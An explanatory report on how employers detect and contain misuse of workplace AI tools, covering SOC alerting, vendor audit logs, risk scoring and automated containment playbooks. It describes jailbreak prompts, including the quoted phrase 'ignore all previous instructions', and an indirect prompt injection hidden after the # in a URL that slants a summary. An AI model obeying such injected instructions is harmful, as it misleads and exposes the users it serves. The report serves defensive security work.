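# Treating signs of AI misuse as security incidents with automated containment

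## What it means to treat AI misuse as a security incident

Many employers that give their staff AI tools, from plain chatbots to assistants that can read company email and files, use software to monitor for signs of misuse, such as a prompt that the tool refused to answer, a customer list pasted into a chatbot, or an account that suddenly requests documents its owner never opens. Some employers report these signs to the security team that handles hackers and malicious software. Some also let software restrict the user immediately, before anyone has reviewed the evidence. "Misuse" here means actions by people, whether the user or an outsider who has taken over the user's account or assistant, and excludes the separate problem of a model acting on its own aims.

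Security teams designed their procedures to deal with intruders. When applied to AI tools, they can also catch employees doing ordinary work, so much depends on what an employer counts as an incident and how it responds.

### From event to containment

This team is the security operations centre (SOC). MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American not-for-profit research company, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. David S describes the routine in *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a 2023 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A security information and event management (SIEM) tool collects logs from systems, links related entries, checks them against rules and issues alerts. Analysts then sort through the alerts.

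An alert is an automatic, unconfirmed notice that something may be wrong. An incident is one or more alerts that the organisation handles as an actual or likely security breach. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts at an earlier stage with the "event", which is anything observable that happens on a computing system, such as a login. Software has to filter adverse events down to a number that people can read. Someone then compares the remaining events with the organisation's criteria and its known false alarms to decide whether to declare an incident.

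Suppose a salesperson pastes a table of customers into a public chatbot. The paste is an event. Data loss prevention (DLP) software, which recognises sensitive data and warns about or blocks its transfer, detects the account numbers and raises an alert. The SIEM links that alert to another from the same morning, for a sign-in from a country where the company has no staff. An analyst who sees both may well declare an incident. Without the foreign sign-in, the salesperson might only get an on-screen reminder.

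The next step after identifying an incident is usually containment, which Nelson and colleagues define as "preventing the expansion of an incident". Many SOCs write their response steps in advance as playbooks, and software can carry out some or all of those steps. Automated containment is a restriction that software imposes without waiting for a person. The NIST guide suggests that organisations consider it, but also recommends that staff still be able to choose containment actions manually. Its examples of automatic containment by an organisation's own technology are quarantining malware, moving a compromised computer to an isolated network and halting an infected program. These all act on machines, whereas containment of AI misuse often restricts a person by blocking an upload or disabling an account. If the software locks out an employee by mistake, that employee cannot work until somebody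 notices.

The NIST guide also takes its definition of an incident from a 2014 US statute. The definition is very broad, covering violations of an organisation's security and acceptable use policies as well as threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Under a literal reading, an employee who uses a forbidden chatbot to tidy up a memo has caused a cybersecurity incident.

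*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), written by consultants at Deloitte Italy, uses a much narrower definition. It counts only events in which someone compromises an AI system, or the data and tools it can reach, through an attack specific to AI. That excludes the memo and the pasted customer table, because neither involved an attack. Two companies with identical staff and tools could therefore report very different numbers of "AI incidents" depending on the definition each uses, so readers need to check the definitions before comparing their figures.

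### Four kinds of event, and the user's part in each

In a jailbreak attempt, a user writes a prompt meant to make the model ignore its rules. Microsoft's 2026 guide to detecting "prompt abuse" gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to ignore all previous instructions and output a confidential document in full. Here the user is the attacker, or at least is behaving like one. The guide treats attempts to extract sensitive data as a separate type, with sample prompts such as "List all salaries in this file". But a payroll clerk might type those same words for a good reason. The request is abusive if the person has no right to see the salaries, which can't be determined from the prompt alone.

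Users' motives also vary. Some want restricted data, some want to see whether a trick from the internet works, and others are testing the system as part of their job. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists jailbreaking as a type of incident but also advises organisations to run simulated prompt attacks on their own systems. If the model refused, nothing has leaked yet, and the sensible first response is to find out what the user wanted and whether the attempts continue. Repeated attempts to reach restricted data can justify cutting the user's access to the tool.

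Users are probably careless far more often than malicious. Sending sensitive data to an AI tool takes one paste, and the person doing it is usually trying to finish a task. Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of UK employees have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and that 51% still do so every week, for tasks such as drafting messages and reports. ("Shadow AI" means AI that staff use without their employer's approval.) In a survey that the Journal of Accountancy covered in November 2025, three-quarters of the employees who used such tools admitted to sharing possibly sensitive information with them, and 57% of those employees said that their direct managers knew. Both sets of figures are self-reported, and Microsoft sells approved alternatives, but conduct that managers know about doesn't look much like sabotage.

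An employee's careless use of AI can have the same legal consequences as a break-in. On 5 May 2026 Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, detected that an unauthorised AI application had exposed sensitive customer information. Its parent company disclosed a material cybersecurity incident to US regulators six days later, in CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), but reported no material effect on operations. *Cybersecurity 8-K Filed for ‘Shadow AI’* (2026), a note for corporate lawyers, describes it as the first such filing over shadow AI. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) presumes that an employee had used the tool, and contrasts the case with the usual outside attack or inside sabotage. Disabling the employee's account afterwards does not recover the data, so the useful response is to stop the transfer, find out what data left and give the employee a safe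 tool.

With indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, document, email or calendar invitation, and an AI tool that reads the content treats the instructions as part of its task. In an example from Microsoft's guide, a finance analyst receives a link to an article on a trusted news site. The attacker has added an instruction after the # sign in the address to summarise the article as highly negative. Browsers don't send the text after the # sign to the site. When the analyst clicks "summarise", the AI tool copies the whole address into its prompt, including the hidden instruction, and produces a slanted summary, even though, according to the guide, "the analyst has done nothing unsafe".

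In this example, the only damage is a misleading summary. An assistant with access to files and email could do more, and because it typically works with its user's permissions, the logs may show the user's name beside actions they never requested. Locking the user out would punish the wrong person and might leave the hidden text in place for the next reader. It makes more sense to block the malicious content and cut off the assistant's access. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend that organisations be able to withdraw an AI agent's access to a single connected system within minutes, without shutting down the whole application.

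Unusual use is the hardest of the four to interpret. Suppose an account that has requested two documents a day from an assistant for a year requests three hundred in one night. A thief may have the employee's password, the employee may be taking client files to a competitor, or there may be an audit in the morning. Nelson and colleagues recommend watching for unusual patterns of activity and unauthorised use of credentials, but caution that anomalies may have benign or malicious causes. Insider-threat analytics, which compare a person's activity with their own past, their peers or their role, can show that the night's activity was unusual but not why.

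The right response differs sharply between these explanations. For a stolen account, it is to end the account's sessions, reset the password immediately and phone the owner. For a suspected insider, it is to preserve evidence and, if the suspicion holds up, involve human resources, as the NIST guide advises for malicious insiders. Phoning the owner would be a mistake in that case. A short pause on bulk downloads is about the only measure that suits both cases, though it will inconvenience the auditor.

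### Why the error rates matter

Three measures describe how far an organisation can trust its alerts. The base rate is the share of all events or users that are harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that the software flags. Precision is the share of flagged events that are harmful.

People often confuse the false positive rate with precision, and vendors do not always make the difference clear. Harmless events outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even a detector with a very low false positive rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Precision is more useful for deciding whether software should lock accounts automatically, because it measures the proportion of locked-out people who deserved it. It also varies between workplaces that use the same software, because the base rate of misuse differs.

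### The dispute over where these signals belong

Those who want AI signals handled through the incident process argue mainly that harm can spread quickly. In a separate 2026 post on incident response for AI, Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first one. On this view, responders should prioritise stopping the harm and investigate at the same time. Microsoft sells security products, but the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, makes a similar point. It says a single failure can expose more data or set off more unintended actions once an organisation connects a language model to email, file storage or business systems.

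Another reason to treat AI misuse as a security incident is that the SOC may never learn of an attack if it does not collect signals from the AI tools themselves. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025) points out that an attacker may not need to break in if asking a company's chatbot the right questions is enough. Meghnagi and colleagues add that such an attack looks like any other successful request to a network monitor. According to a Microsoft post that TechInformed covered in June 2026, security teams already investigate prompt injection attempts and unexpected data access in Microsoft's AI services.

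The visibility argument is hard to fault, but it supports collecting signals, not acting on them automatically. The speed argument does support automatic action, though in fewer cases than its defenders tend to suggest. It applies to a hijacked assistant that can send email on its own, and to an upload, which is over in a second and which no later review can undo. It applies much less well to a curious employee typing jailbreak prompts, who works at human speed. Microsoft also observes that escalating a matter unnecessarily does little harm, while escalating late can do a great deal. That is true of telling a colleague about a worry, but suspending someone's account is a more serious step.

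Others regard most of these events as policy slips and would respond with guidance. The NCSC's advice on shadow IT (any technology that staff use without approval) asks organisations to take a "no-blame approach" and find out what need drove people to the tool. It reasons that if an employer punishes one person, colleagues stop mentioning their own workarounds and the security team sees less than before. The agency took the same line on AI in September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that it advised organisations to reduce shadow AI rather than try to eliminate it, and that David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, said they cannot hope to block every AI tool. According to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, the agency expects staff to keep adopting new services before anyone has assessed them where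 security policies fail to meet business needs.

The survey figures support this view. If seven in ten employees have used an unapproved tool, an employer that bans such tools and treats every violation as an incident would have incident files on most of its workforce. But the NCSC's advice also warns that unapproved tools can lead to data breaches and lost intellectual property. Community Bank's customers would presumably have preferred the bank to block the upload rather than talk to the employee afterwards.

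An employer can block an upload without blaming the person who tried it. Recognising that these are separate decisions resolves much of the dispute. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework already leaves room for this distinction. Under it, teams should first check whether odd behaviour is a security incident, balance automated detection with human oversight, and consider how containment would affect the business. The rest of the dispute is largely factual and depends on how many flagged events are harmful, how much harm a wrong restriction does, and whether people who expect restrictions start hiding what they do.

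### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence answers all of those questions. Theory can show how precise a detector must be for automatic action to do more good than harm, but only given the base rate of attacks and the harm done by a missed attack and by a wrongful lockout. Controlled tests come closer to measurement because the testers know which examples are harmful and can count both false alarms and misses. But they also choose the proportion of attacks, and a test set in which half the prompts are attacks will make precision look far better than it would be in an office where attacks are rare.

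Records from deployed systems show the real mix of activity. But analysts mostly check what the software flagged, so an attack that raised no alert may never be counted. The company publishing the records also often sells the software. Interviews and surveys are more useful for studying the effects on people, such as whether analysts stop reading alerts or employees move to their own phones, though they are limited by what people remember and will admit.

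AI providers run their own abuse monitoring to detect customers who break their rules, and some publish how many accounts they have banned. These totals show the scale of enforcement, but not its precision unless the provider also counts mistaken bans. Case reports can trace how one failure unfolded and so prove that it can happen. They are a poor guide to how often it does, because the public seldom hears about a restriction that quietly worked or that locked out the wrong person for an hour.

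## How use of AI tools becomes a security alert

Suppose an accountant tells Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, to ignore its earlier instructions and print the board's pay review in full. Copilot refuses. Soon afterwards, an analyst in the company's security operations center (SOC) may see an alert naming the accountant, but the log behind the alert does not include what the accountant typed.

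Most of what outsiders know about this process comes from vendors' technical documents. These are good evidence of what the software records, but they hardly ever give an error rate, so it is hard to judge from them how well the software works.

### From the keyboard to the analyst's screen

A filter checks the prompt before Copilot acts on it. According to *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks* (Nakibly, 2025), Copilot blocks the prompt if the filter decides that the user typed an attack. If the filter finds hostile instructions inside a file that Copilot has opened, Copilot ignores them. The log links a typed attack to the user's message and a hidden one to the file, so an analyst can at least tell whether to start with the user or with whoever edited the file.

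According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit record also includes the user, the time, the application, and every file or email that Copilot used for its answer. For each file, it gives the location, the sensitivity label (a tag such as "Confidential"), and whether Copilot read or changed the file. The prompt appears only as an ID number. One Microsoft post lists prompt content as part of the log, but the company's June 2026 playbook for investigators contradicts it: "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text." To read the text, an analyst has to use a separate compliance tool.

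The record then passes to Microsoft's threat-detection software, Defender, and on to Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel. A blocked prompt does not automatically raise an alert there. According to Nakibly, Defender's ready-made Copilot alerts fire when the attempt comes from a user, internet address or session that Microsoft already rates as risky. If the accountant is at their usual desk, the blocked prompt will probably stay in a table until somebody searches for it. The same prompt from a suspicious address produces an alert, and the analyst can then disable the account.

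Microsoft takes a different approach to chatbots that companies build for themselves on its Azure cloud, where a filter called Prompt Shields checks the prompts. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (Hadidi, 2025) lists one alert for jailbreak attempts that the filter blocked and another for attempts that it detected but let through, either because of the customer's settings or because the detection had low confidence. Both alerts have "medium" severity. A SOC that sorts its queue by severity will therefore give a high-confidence block the same priority as a low-confidence detection, even though only the latter prompt reached the model.

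These Azure alerts can include the prompt's text only if the customer has turned that feature on. *Defender for AI services* (Swift, 2025) also describes the user's ID and IP address as optional. Without them, an analyst may know which chatbot received the attack but not who sent it.

### Pasted data and risky prompts

Copilot's filter doesn't cover the accountant pasting the company ledger into ChatGPT in a browser. To detect that, the company needs DLP software in the browser, on the device or on the network. Microsoft can log use of other companies' AI tools this way, but it charges for each record and keeps it for 180 days. Its device monitoring works only on computers the company has enrolled, and covers files that people view, copy, share or print in Edge and Chrome.

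Microsoft's compliance software, Purview, also collects signals about the user. Microsoft's *Insider Risk Management- Risky AI usage* (2024) defines a risky prompt as one that contains sensitive information or shows "risky intent", and a sensitive response as one that contains sensitive information or draws on sensitive files or sites. Reviewers can read the prompt and response together, which gives them much more information than the audit log does. Purview replaces users' names with pseudonyms by default. Just visiting an AI website can also count as a signal, according to Microsoft's deployment guidance.

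Microsoft ships Purview's indicators switched off. After an administrator enables them, Purview starts scoring a user only when a triggering event occurs, such as a resignation date from the human resources system or a serious DLP alert. The scores can raise the user's insider risk level, which can change what the user is allowed to do.

These scores don't reflect all DLP alerts. Purview's indicator for serious DLP alerts includes those about email and files in Microsoft's cloud storage, but not those from laptops, Teams or Copilot. If DLP software on the accountant's laptop detects the ledger being sent to a chatbot, that alert will not appear in the accountant's insider-risk file. Microsoft says this is by design, but a company could easily assume that its systems share everything and never find out otherwise.

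### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply

Companies that buy AI tools directly from these providers receive logs, which differ most in how they handle conversation text.

OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes a feed that contains conversations, uploaded files and user details. In December 2025 the company added logs of sign-ins, administrators' actions and use of Codex, its coding agent, all available within minutes.

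Anthropic provides activity records and message text separately. Its Activity Feed records who did what and when. The sample entry in Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* shows a new chat as an email address, an IP address, a browser, a time and a chat ID. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* explains that customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can fetch the messages with a key that has wider permissions. Companies that only build their own software on Claude cannot get prompts this way. The feed also logs each request for compliance data, so an employer can check which key somebody used to read colleagues' chats.

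The details Google logs depend on the product. For Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office applications, *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists fields for the user, application, action, time, network and device. An entry might show that the accountant summarised a document at 10:14, but the listed fields don't include the document's name or the request. Since September 2025, a separate Gmail log has recorded each message that Gemini opens on a user's behalf, according to Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025). Investigators can search the text of Gemini app chats in Vault, Google's tool for legal requests.

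Employers using Gemini Enterprise, a separate product for searching company data and running agents, must decide in advance whether to record the text of prompts. Google Cloud's *Access Gemini Enterprise usage audit logs with Cloud Logging* shows that the log replaces prompts with a placeholder unless an administrator turns on content logging. With content logging on, the log stores everything staff type, including personal information. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud links Gemini Enterprise logs to BigQuery*, reports that investigators can then find the exact text behind a blocked-prompt alert. This can help clear an innocent employee, but it also leaves the company with a large store of private conversations to protect.

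| Record | Who and when | Files | Prompt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Copilot audit log | User, time, application | Name, location and sensitivity label | No, only a message ID |
| Microsoft, Purview risk alert | Pseudonym by default | Sensitive files behind a response | Yes |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise logs | User and time | Uploaded files | Yes |
| Anthropic, Activity Feed | User, time, internet address, browser | File names on file events | No, but Claude Enterprise customers can fetch it |
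| Google, Gemini in Workspace | User, time, network, device | Not among the listed fields | No, but Vault holds Gemini app chats |
| Google Cloud, Gemini Enterprise | User and time, if the administrator enables it | Documents behind an answer | Only with content logging on |

### How a SIEM connects the records

A SIEM links an AI record to other logs by matching details that both contain. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* lists the useful ones: the user ID for matching with the company's sign-in system, the internet address for network logs, the browser details for the inventory of company devices, and the time for any other log. An analyst can then check whether the accountant signed in from their usual laptop and which files were opened on that laptop just before the chat.

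Even simple matches can fail because email addresses change, so Anthropic recommends using the user ID. Google warns that after an administrator renames a user, searches no longer return events under the old name, so an employee who changes their surname may seem to have no history.

A more worrying problem is that a search can link unrelated events. *The invisible attack surface* (Raae_ and Chavarria, 2025) includes a search, described as ready for production use, for staff who send company data to outside chatbots. It looks for a device that contacted one of eight AI web addresses, and for a sensitive-looking file that the same user created, changed, copied or renamed on that device within four hours. A file can qualify because its name or folder includes a word such as "legal" or "finance". The search doesn't check whether the file was sent anywhere. If an accountant saves a spreadsheet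 in the finance folder at ten and asks ChatGPT for a recipe at noon, the search gives the match at least medium priority, or high priority if there are twenty such files.

Another search in the same post looks for heavy AI use at night and at weekends. It estimates each user's time zone by treating their busiest hour as 2 p.m., but it appears to apply the correction backwards. For an employee in New York whose use peaks at 2 p.m., it places the peak at midnight and counts ordinary afternoon use as night-time activity. The post says that the time zones are approximate and that analysts should check them, but someone could still schedule the search in a SIEM and let it run for months.

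Microsoft's June 2026 playbook has a tighter rule for AI systems on Azure. According to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*, the rule is triggered when a model response contains login credentials and, within an hour, someone lists the system's access keys or changes its deployment. A thief might well do either after getting the credentials, so the second event adds evidence. An administrator could also do so during routine work, but the two events are much less likely to coincide by chance than a saved spreadsheet and a visit to ChatGPT.

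### Microsoft's method for reconstructing what happened

Under Microsoft's playbook, investigators work through scope, context and signal, in that order. In the accountant's case, they would first establish who used Copilot, when, and through which service, and build a timeline of the account's activity. They would then check which files Copilot opened, what data it may have exposed, and whether that fits the accountant's normal work. They would weigh the jailbreak flag only after those checks.

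This order is sensible because the flag alone is weak evidence. TechInformed notes that the playbook treats it as a potential jailbreak, not a confirmed attack. The playbook also recommends a check when one user generates more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, but cautions that a keen user, an automated workflow or a test can produce the same number. If the timeline shows one refused prompt, no files opened and a normal sign-in, the accountant was probably being nosy. If it shows a sign-in from a new country and forty confidential files opened in the next ten minutes, the same flag points to a likely account theft.

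Investigators who still need the text can request it through Purview's search tools. For AI agents, which can act with less supervision, the playbook adds questions about which agents exist, what data and outside tools they can reach, and whether they require users to sign in. Some agents allow anonymous use, and these may leave a full record of what they did without identifying who used them.

Microsoft's March 2026 guide is broader but less detailed. Its five steps are finding out which AI tools staff use, monitoring prompts, restricting access, investigating incidents, and continuing oversight. It applies them to the case of the finance analyst whose summariser followed an instruction hidden after the # sign in a web address. Microsoft proposes that investigators use Sentinel to connect the AI activity with outside web addresses and file access, and says Purview's audit logs provide a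 detailed record of prompts and documents.

That seems optimistic for this example. The news site's logs will not contain the instruction, because the browser never sent it there. The best evidence is the full prompt that the summariser assembled, but the summariser was an unapproved tool, so the company may never have collected its prompts. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that logs should keep the raw prompt. For documents that a model retrieves, it would also have logs keep the content, its source and a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes. It is a position paper and does not test the idea, but the summariser case supports it, because a log of names, times and files would show only that an analyst summarised a news article.

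### Does a blocked prompt still matter?

Copilot refused the accountant's request, so no data leaked. Microsoft still wants security teams to see refusals. Nakibly argues that after a failed attempt, a determined attacker keeps rewording the prompt until something works. Blocking each prompt does not stop the person from sending more. Zhang and colleagues likewise list repeated attempts to get past refusals as a route to misuse.

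This is convincing as a description of attackers, but an analyst sees a blocked prompt and has to work out whether an attacker sent it. The analyst cannot infer from attackers' retries how many blocked prompts come from attackers, and Nakibly gives no figures for that or for how often a second attempt follows.

Some blocked prompts come from curious employees or from security staff testing the system. In Swift's workshop, participants deliberately trigger jailbreak, phishing-link and suspicious-software alerts to check that detection works. Swift compares the exercise to EICAR, a harmless file for testing antivirus software. Those alerts look real unless the SOC knows who is testing and when.

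The filter can also be wrong, or right about the text and wrong about the person. Hadidi points out that an innocent user may paste in a prompt that contains invisible malicious characters. (How often filters make mistakes is a matter for controlled tests.)

Ignoring single refusals and looking for repeated ones helps somewhat, but people whose legitimate request hits a faulty filter also reword it and try again, as do people curious about what the tool will refuse. What the person changes between attempts is more informative. An accountant who asks for the same quarterly report in four different ways probably wants the report, but one who moves from the pay review to the payroll passwords and then to client bank details is less likely to have an innocent reason. The analyst needs the prompts to tell these cases apart, and the Copilot audit log leaves them out.

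Microsoft's argument is therefore best read as a case for recording blocked prompts and reviewing them when something else about the user or session is suspicious. Defender's own Copilot alerts already follow roughly that rule. A refusal alone is weak grounds for opening an incident.

### What the records miss

The process described so far works only if the accountant uses a tool, an account and a device that the company monitors. The company has the fullest records on staff who keep to approved tools, and may have none on those who avoid them.

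Personal accounts are the simplest gap in monitoring. Anthropic supplies transcripts of sessions on a user's computer only while the user is signed in with a Claude Enterprise account, and OpenAI's business logs cover only the company's own workspace. A search for visits to chatgpt.com may show that an employee used ChatGPT, but not whether the account was personal, because work and personal accounts use the same address.

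Purview's device signals require enrolled Windows or Mac computers, so even a visit to a chatbot can go unrecorded on a home computer or private phone. An employee who photographs a screen with their own phone and uploads the picture to a chatbot leaves no trace in any of the logs described here.

Unapproved tools can go undetected when nobody adds them to the list. Raae_ and Chavarria's eight addresses, for example, do not include DeepSeek. Monitoring can also miss software that a company's own developers build. Enkrypt AI's *OpenAI Compliance API*, a security vendor's guide, notes that applications built on OpenAI's programming interface do not appear in the ChatGPT Enterprise compliance logs. A company may therefore have no record of the prompts from an application it has approved, tested and given access to customer data, unless the developers add their own logging.

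Finally, the text may no longer be available. If a customer switches off Anthropic's compliance feed, most activity during the gap is permanently lost, although the feed records who switched it off. Some customers also have agreements under which Anthropic retains no data, and their sessions never appear in the feed. An employee can also remove evidence without special access. When a user deletes a chat in Claude, the company can still see that the chat existed and when the user deleted it, but can no longer read it. Anthropic advises customers who must keep such material to copy it into their own archive as it arrives, because Anthropic cannot restore it once an investigation has begun.

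## How alerts trigger automatic containment

Once a company has an alert, it can let software respond without waiting for an analyst. Microsoft sells both main designs. Adaptive Protection, which mostly concerns employees, rates users on their recent behaviour and tightens the rules for those who look risky. Automatic attack disruption is mostly for intruders. It links alerts that seem to belong to one attack, then cuts off the accounts and devices the attacker appears to control. Either system can leave an employee unable to open their email.

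### Risk levels that change what a user may do

Suppose the accountant who asked Copilot for the board's pay review spends the next few days pasting payroll data into prompts and downloads a batch of confidential files. *Insider Risk Management empowering risky AI usage visibility and security investigations* (Borges, 2024) lists risky Copilot prompts, sensitive Copilot responses and risky prompts in other AI tools among the indicators that can raise a user's insider risk level. Attempts at prompt injection can also raise it.

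In Microsoft's Adaptive Protection, a user's risk level is Minor, Moderate or Elevated. Administrators set the conditions for each level, such as how many times a day a user sends data out of the company. Microsoft's *Understand and configure risk levels in Adaptive Protection* gives an example in which the software groups ten events, including downloads rated high severity, into one "insight". In this example, the user needs two more high-severity insights to reach Elevated.

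DLP rules can then use the level as a condition. Microsoft's *Configure Adaptive Protection* describes a set-up that blocks Elevated users from actions such as sharing files, lets Moderate users override the block if they give a reason, and shows Minor users a tip. The software could therefore stop one accountant from sending a client a file that another accountant could send. The levels update continuously in both directions, so a restriction can also lift without anyone deciding that it should.

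Conditional Access, the part of Microsoft's sign-in system that decides which applications a user may open, can use the same level. Borges suggests blocking high-risk users from Copilot or from confidential SharePoint sites. But in a 2024 notice, Microsoft announced that its default policy would block Elevated users from all Microsoft 365 applications. An accountant who reached Elevated through Copilot prompts could also lose Outlook, Word and Teams, and so lose the usual ways to ask what had happened. A company that only wants to stop the prompts has to narrow the policy itself.

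The settings determine how much of this happens without human review. For organisations that want few false positives, Microsoft recommends reserving Elevated for users with a confirmed alert. An unconfirmed high-severity alert makes the user Moderate, and a less severe alert makes them Minor. This is sensible because unconfirmed suspicion leads only to some friction, and a reviewer looks at the evidence before the software blocks anyone. Under the three-insight rule, the software can block a user without that review, so knowing that a company uses Adaptive Protection is not enough to tell whether a person reviews the evidence beforehand.

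The quick setup option also distinguishes less between risk levels than it could. It automatically creates DLP policies, which Microsoft advises administrators to look out for. Each policy has one rule for Elevated users and another for both Moderate and Minor users, so unless someone edits the policy, a high-severity alert and a trivial one can lead to the same treatment.

### Automatic attack disruption

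Microsoft describes attack disruption in three stages. Its Defender software links signals from devices, user accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, identifies which accounts and devices the attacker controls, and restricts them while the attack is still going on. In an email-fraud example from Microsoft, an intruder creates one rule that forwards the victim's email and another that empties the sent folder to hide the evidence. A forwarding rule alone would be weak grounds for locking anyone out, because staff forward email for many ordinary reasons, but the case is much stronger when there are other signs of an intruder.

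Defender can block a suspicious device from communicating with other devices, or isolate it from most of the network while keeping its connection to security services. It can "contain" a user, which blocks the account on protected devices but leaves it active in the sign-in system, or it can disable the account. Microsoft also describes forced password resets. According to Microsoft, a newer feature called predictive shielding applies restrictions where Defender predicts the attacker will go next. By design, this can affect accounts that nobody has attacked yet.

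Microsoft says, based on its own production data, that it keeps the precision of containment at 99% or higher. It also says it runs new detectors in an audit mode before release. Its examples are mostly ransomware and email fraud. The accountant's refused prompt should not trigger disruption, because the software acts on whole incidents rather than single indicators. A thief who used the accountant's password to search company files through Copilot might well trigger it, though probably because of the sign-in and the mailbox activity.

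Companies have to write their own playbooks for attacks specific to AI. Microsoft's *Create AI Incident Response Playbooks in Sentinel* suggests revoking an AI agent's credentials, quarantining the connection that software uses to reach a model, and retrieving the full history of prompts and responses. A playbook can run automatically or wait for an analyst to start it. Microsoft's audit mode does not validate rules that customers write, so customers have to test those rules themselves.

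An analyst can reverse a disruption by opening Defender's Action center, selecting the action and choosing "Undo", according to Microsoft's instructions for small businesses. This takes seconds, but someone must first notice that the restriction was a mistake and then decide that the account is safe, which takes longer.

Companies can also limit the automation in advance. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exempt particular users, device groups and internet addresses, though Microsoft advises against doing so. For device groups, administrators can choose full automation, require approval for some or all remediation, or turn off automated responses. To opt out of attack disruption entirely, a company must open a support case and explain why. It will still receive the alerts.

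Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* notes that exemptions from automated responses do not apply to responses triggered by custom detections. If a company exempts its chief administrator and a colleague later writes a rule that disables accounts after suspicious AI activity, that rule can still disable the administrator's account.

### What each action stops and whom it can hurt

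The table lists actions roughly from mildest to most severe. Vendors explain how to undo these actions but rarely say how long that takes in practice, so the last column gives estimates based on how each control works.

| Action | What it stops | Who suffers if it is wrong | How quickly someone can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the user | Careless mistakes, if the user reads the warning | The user, for a few seconds | Nothing to reverse |
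| Block one prompt | That request, but not a reworded one | A user with a legitimate question | At once if the user can rephrase; days if the filter needs changing |
| Require a fresh sign-in | A thief who has a stolen session but cannot pass the sign-in checks | The user, briefly, unless their phone is at home | Minutes, and the user can do it |
| Stop uploads | Data leaving by that route | Staff with deadlines, and their clients | At once with an override; otherwise when an administrator acts or the risk level falls |
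| Cut a data connector | An assistant's access to one source, such as email | Everyone who uses the assistant with that source | Minutes, or longer if users must grant access again |
| End sessions | An intruder who is signed in and cannot sign in again | The user, who may lose unsaved work | Minutes, through a new sign-in |
| Disable the account | Nearly all new activity under the user's name | The user, who cannot work, and colleagues who depend on them | Seconds once an analyst decides; hours if nobody is on duty |
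| Suspend an AI agent's credentials | The agent's access to every system that accepts those credentials | Everyone who relies on the agent | Minutes to restore access; longer to repair half-finished work |

Suspending an agent's credentials comes last because it could stop invoice processing for a whole department, even though nobody is accused of anything. But the order is not fixed. If the agent only sorts one employee's calendar, suspending it is much milder than disabling that employee's account.

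Requiring a fresh sign-in is useful partly because it gives the analyst new information. If the accountant passes the check on their usual phone, account theft becomes less likely, though the accountant may still be taking files to a competitor. Warnings have a drawback in that case, because a dishonest employee who receives one learns that someone is watching.

Severe actions don't always take effect quickly, either. Expel, a company that runs security monitoring for others, lists separate commands for disabling a cloud account, revoking its sign-in sessions and invalidating the tokens that renew them. An access token already issued can keep working for about an hour. If a playbook disables the account without revoking its sessions, the employee can't sign in again, but an intruder who is already signed in may keep access for the rest of that hour.

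### A playbook for prompt injection

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework includes sample playbooks based on CACAO, a standard format that lets software run response steps. The one for prompt injection works as follows:

1. Software scans users' prompts, retrieved documents and agents' settings for known attack patterns. *Automatic.*
2. If it finds none, the playbook ends. *Automatic.*
3. If it finds one, the playbook identifies where the hostile text came from. *Automatic.*
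4. The response depends on the source. *Automatic, with human review afterwards for sessions and agents.*
   - For text in a user's prompt, the playbook suspends the session and alerts a person to review the prompt history.
   - For text in a retrieved document, it applies stricter checks, ranks the document lower or removes the content.
   - For text in an agent's settings, it takes the agent offline and starts a security review.
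5. It sends the SOC an alert with a trace of what happened. *Automatic.*
6. It records the incident in the SIEM or an internal register. *Automatic.*

The playbook explicitly assigns only the scan to software, but no step from the scan to the restriction requires a person's approval. The format does allow for human review, since the Coalition's playbook for poisoned training data includes a manual step in which someone reviews the scores and confirms that poisoning is likely. A company could add a similar step before the software takes an agent offline.

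The framework's rule for taking a model offline might also apply when software automatically contains an agent. That rule makes the incident commander accountable, while engineers do the work and legal staff advise. An agent is not quite the same thing as a model, so a company that adopts both the rule and automatic containment should decide beforehand whether the rule covers agents. Otherwise the software will act before the commander hears about the incident.

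Step 4 also uses the source of the text as a guide to who is responsible. If the accountant pastes in a supplier's email that contains hidden instructions, the hostile text arrives in a user's prompt, which triggers suspension of the accountant's session. The human reviewer may quickly see what happened, but the playbook doesn't specify who should release the session or by when. The suspension is meant to be temporary, but the playbook ends with a log entry, so the length of the suspension depends on how soon somebody reads the alert.

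### Machine speed and human approval

The best-documented argument for automatic action is Microsoft's published case about QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. A user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code. Defender raised two alerts at 09:23:20. Without an analyst, it linked the alerts and chose a response in 102 seconds, then isolated the device in another 26. Microsoft reports no further malicious activity on the device.

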